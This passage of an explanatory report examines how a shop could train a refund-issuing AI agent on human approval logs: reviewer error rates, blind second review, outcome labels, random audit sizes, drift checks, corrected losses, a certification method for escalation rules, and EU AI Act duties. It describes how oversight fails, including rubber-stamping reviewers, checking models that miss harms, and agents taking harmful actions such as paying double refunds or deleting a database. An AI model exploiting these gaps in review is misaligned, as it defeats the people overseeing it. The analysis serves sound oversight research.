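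An approval log contains no probabilities, so the shop would have to ask reviewers how sure they are. The experiment also used only one kind of image, and its participants had chosen to compete, so the effect may be larger or smaller for refunds.

### Second opinions

A blind second reviewer judges a case without seeing the agent's proposal or the first verdict. This keeps the reviewer from following the proposal, as the Nottingham mammogram readers followed the AI tool when they overlooked cancers it had left unmarked. Blind review is slow because the reviewer has to work out the answer instead of clicking, so the shop would probably use it on a random sample of approvals. It fails if neither reviewer can see the card company's records.

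A majority vote among people who see the same screen can make the labels worse. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students looking for blast cells missed 51.1% of them when only 10% of the cells were blasts. Majority votes of seven students missed even more because most students were making the same mistake.

The permission prompts in Anthropic's study would have an even bigger problem. Each tester had a 13.6% chance of refusing a dangerous command. If three such people voted independently, the chance that at least two refused would be:

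0.136³ + 3 × 0.136² × 0.864 = 0.05

The vote would stop only 5% of dangerous commands. Letting any one of the three veto a command would stop about 35%, but it would also block about 9% of routine commands if each of the three refuses 3% of them.

A second AI model is cheaper than a second person and doesn't get tired, but it also misses some problems, as Anthropic found with auto mode. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) tested rules that release an answer to a financial question once a checking model has given high scores several times in a row. Even after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 out of 1, 5.72% of the released answers were wrong. When the rule required three consecutive perfect scores, none of the released answers were wrong, but only 1.3% of answers met that standard. If a developer replaces human verdicts with a model's, the next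 agent may learn the model's mistakes, which are probably more consistent than a tired person's.

### Later outcomes

The shop could also label each action by its outcome. When preparing its training data, it would match each approved refund with the card company's records and any later reversal. The double payment in entry 1 would then be labeled a bad action, even though reviewer A approved it. Most of the extra work is linking the records, but the shop would also have to wait for the outcomes.

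Suppose the shop discovers 40% of double payments within 30 days and 90% within 90 days. If it retrains after 30 days and counts every unchallenged refund as good, 60% of the double payments get the wrong label, compared with 10% if it waits 90 days. It can still estimate the total early, because eight discoveries in 30 days suggest about 20 double payments (8 ÷ 0.4). But it can't tell which of the remaining refunds are the other 12, so it should mark recent unchallenged refunds as "unknown" instead of "good".

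Some outcomes never become known, as with rejected refunds and overpayments that no customer reports. An outcome can also be good by luck, as when the Waymo car drove past the school bus without hitting anyone. Outcomes make the best labels when somebody outside the shop keeps complete records that the agent can't change.

### Random audits

The shop has to have people review a random share of all actions, including those that a spending limit or standing permission would let through, because planted cases and outcomes don't fill the gaps left by partial review. The software makes a random draw for each proposed action and logs the probability of review. That probability can be 100% for large refunds and 2% for small ones, but it should never be zero. With the probability logged, the shop can later use inverse-probability weighting without guessing why each case went to review. People can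 check small, reversible actions after the agent carries them out, but they need to check irreversible ones beforehand.

How many audits are enough depends on how rare the harm has to be. If a share q of approvals is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1% and n at 300, this is 4.9%. So if 300 randomly chosen approvals contain no harmful action, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its approvals are harmful. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 it needs about 3,000 clean audits. The sample has to be larger if the auditors find any harmful actions:

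| Harmful actions found | Audits needed to show a rate below 1% | Audits needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 |

Reviewer A spent 14 minutes on the empty parcel. At that rate, 300 audits take 70 hours and 3,000 take 700. The result applies only to the group the shop sampled, so to show that each of ten product categories has a harm rate below 1%, the shop needs 300 clean audits in every category. It would also have to repeat the audits for a new version of the agent, which may make different mistakes.

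The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every harmful action. If they catch only half, 300 clean audits show that the rate is below 2%. If they are no more attentive than Anthropic's testers were, the limit is about 7%. Auditing 300 cases carefully is better than clicking through 3,000.

Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for some actions, since it allows up to 1,000 harmful approvals in a million. The shop can't rely on sampling for actions as harmful as deleting a database, so it needs to review all of them or prevent the agent from taking them.

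### Detecting drift

Yu and colleagues, who found that code reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time, recommend three checks but did not test them. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' work, send long runs of approvals to a second reviewer, and show reviewers a chart of their approval rate alongside defects that appeared later. Rotation may keep reviewers from forming habits, but it also interrupts their experience with the agents' work, and a change of reviewers can look like drift in the log.

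Streak audits, which flag long runs of approvals, work best where rejections are common. A code reviewer who approves 42% of pull requests has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of approving ten in a row, so such a run is worth checking. A reviewer who approves 97% of prompts has a 22% chance of approving 50 in a row, even if their standards never change. At that approval rate, the organization would have to check many runs in which nothing had gone wrong, or set the threshold so high that the audit rarely flagged anything.

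The most direct check is to have people relabel old cases. The shop could pick 60, including some borderline ones, and mix them into each reviewer's queue every month with the earlier verdicts hidden. Because the cases haven't changed, a consistent change in the verdicts must come from the reviewers or the policy. Suppose a reviewer reverses 12 of the 60 verdicts, 11 of them from rejection to approval. If each reversal were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.6% of the time. A seven-to-five split would not be a sign of drift.

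At two minutes a case, this takes each reviewer two hours a month. Reviewers may start to remember the cases, so the shop should gradually replace some of them and keep enough old ones to compare. It also needs to record the date of every policy change. If late refunds became acceptable in May, the shop should relabel or drop the rejections from March. If the policy stayed the same, it should check the verdicts from June instead.

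### Changes to the training

Once the shop has estimated how often its reviewers make mistakes, it can adjust the training for them. Natarajan and colleagues, whose work on noisy labels gave the adjusted cut-off for Claude Code's approvals, also derived a corrected loss. Let G be the loss if the model treats an action as good, and B the loss if it treats the action as bad. If reviewers approve 86.4% of bad actions and 97% of good ones, training uses:

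- approved action: 1.28G − 0.28B
- rejected action: 9.15B − 8.15G

The errors cancel out when averaged over many verdicts, and the loss is what it would have been with correct labels. But each rejection has a very large effect, and the weights are sensitive to the estimated error rates. If reviewers approved 86 of 100 planted bad actions, the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 91%, and the 9.15 could be from about 5 to 16. The correction also assumes that reviewers miss every kind of bad action equally often. If they catch wrong prices but miss double payments, the shop needs a separate estimate for each.

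A simpler option is to give instant approvals less weight, using planted cases to work out how much less. Suppose reviewers approve 60% of bad actions and 62% of good ones within five seconds. A fast approval then multiplies the odds that an action is bad by 0.97, so it is almost no evidence that the action was good. If they approve another 10% of bad actions and 30% of good ones after a longer look, a slow approval cuts those odds to a third of what they were. Without such figures, review time is a poor guide to how much weight an approval deserves. Simple refunds deserve quick decisions, and the students tested by Wen and colleagues spent slightly longer on the programs that misled them more. Some logs also count the time a case waited in the queue. The shop should apply the weights separately to each kind of refund, or simple refunds will have almost no weight in the training data.

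A protected store of independent labels helps with several faults. It would hold verdicts from blind reviews of randomly chosen cases, along with outcomes from outside records. The developer would include one part in every round of training, because Taori and Hashimoto's limit on a model's bias depends on a steady supply of labels the model did not influence. The developer would use the other part only for testing. The store becomes less useful as policies change, and if a developer keeps choosing whichever version scores best on the same test cases, the scores will gradually become too high.

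Retraining less often leaves more time for outcomes and audit results to come in. A company that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does, can't wait 90 days to learn whether a refund was a double payment. But retraining less often doesn't lower the level at which errors settle, because that depends on how many labels copy the agent and how much new error each round adds. It also delays corrections the shop already knows how to make.

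The most cautious choice is to use the log only for tests. In the procedure that Microsoft describes for its sample company, engineers turn rejections into test cases and leave the model's weights alone. Reviewers pick the reason for a rejection from a list, which Microsoft says takes three seconds. That may discourage rejections less than typing a reason would, although Microsoft gives no evidence on this. The training unit also ranks the examples:

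priority = 0.4 × confidence mismatch + 0.3 × novelty + 0.3 × frequency

A rejected proposal ranks higher if the agent was confident in it, because the agent would have escalated it anyway if unsure.

This procedure can't reveal wrong approvals, because every test is made from a rejection. The shop could fix that by adding bad approvals found in its audits. A smaller problem is that Microsoft's sample code takes the first 20 rejections in each category instead of a random 20, so the tests may all come from the same few days.

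There appear to be no published tests of these training changes on real approval logs. The mathematics behind the corrected loss is sound, but nobody seems to have shown how much the loss helps an agent whose reviewers make the kinds of mistakes people make at work.

### Certifying a rule before deployment

Cho and Sun published a method in November 2026 for deciding in advance which AI answers can go out without human review. In their set-up, one model answers a question and another scores the answer and suggests improvements. The first model can then try again. An escalation rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. If no answer reaches the score within that limit, the question goes to a person.

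To choose a rule, the organisation first runs the models on pilot tasks, using a randomly chosen minimum score for each task. Experts grade the first answer that reaches the score. For every rule, the method then calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were right at the organisation's limit:

P(Bin(R, α) ≤ B)

Here R is the number of graded answers that the rule would have released, B is how many of those were wrong, and α is the highest acceptable error rate. Bin(R, α) is the number of errors in R answers when each has a chance α of being wrong. A small result is evidence that the rule is safe. Because the method tests many rules, one could pass by luck, so the method sets a stricter standard for each. It then picks the passing rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, every question goes to a person.

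The method guarantees that the chosen rule stays within the error limit with a probability the organisation sets beforehand. Cho and Sun used an error limit of 5%, a probability of at least 90%, three minimum scores and up to ten attempts. Under those settings, 88 graded answers without an error are enough to approve a rule that allows all ten attempts.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about company accounts. With 1,000 graded answers, it released only 2.5% of answers on average, because it approved no rule in 27 of 30 trials. With 5,000, it released 24.17%, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. On a harder set of questions, it approved no rule even with 800 graded answers, although the best rule had an error rate of only 1.48% in the calibration data. When they raised the limit to 10%, the method approved that rule in 22 of 30 trials.

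Grading takes the most effort, and the number of graded answers needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit. In a simulation with a limit of 10%, the method needed 600 graded answers to reach its target when the true rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this rise. Running the models more often without expert grading doesn't help, because it shows how often answers pass the check, not whether they are right.

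In the case study, the grades came from the benchmark's own answers, which the researchers had corrected, so the test did not include experts' mistakes. If a shop's experts approved everything, the method would certify a rule that paid double refunds. The guarantee also covers the average error rate, not how severe the worst error is. It holds only while both models and the mix of tasks stay the same, so it no longer applies once the agent is retrained on its log. The shop would have to collect new grades for every version, which is feasible if it retrains twice a year but not every night.

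### What EU law will require

The European Union's 2024 AI Act addresses feedback loops and automation bias, but only in systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring and credit scoring. An agent that issues refunds for phone cases would normally fall outside these rules.

Paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page applies to high-risk systems that keep learning once they are on sale or in use. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. Retraining a hiring agent on approvals of its own proposals could easily create such a loop. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers a company that retrains its agent offline and releases a new version every few months. The text doesn't prescribe a method or set a limit on the error.

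Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since wrong recommendations misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial despite their training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard this duty is to enforce and argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A company that uses an agent often decides how many cases its reviewers handle and whether they must explain a rejection, and both can affect what they approve.

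Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. High-risk systems in use before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
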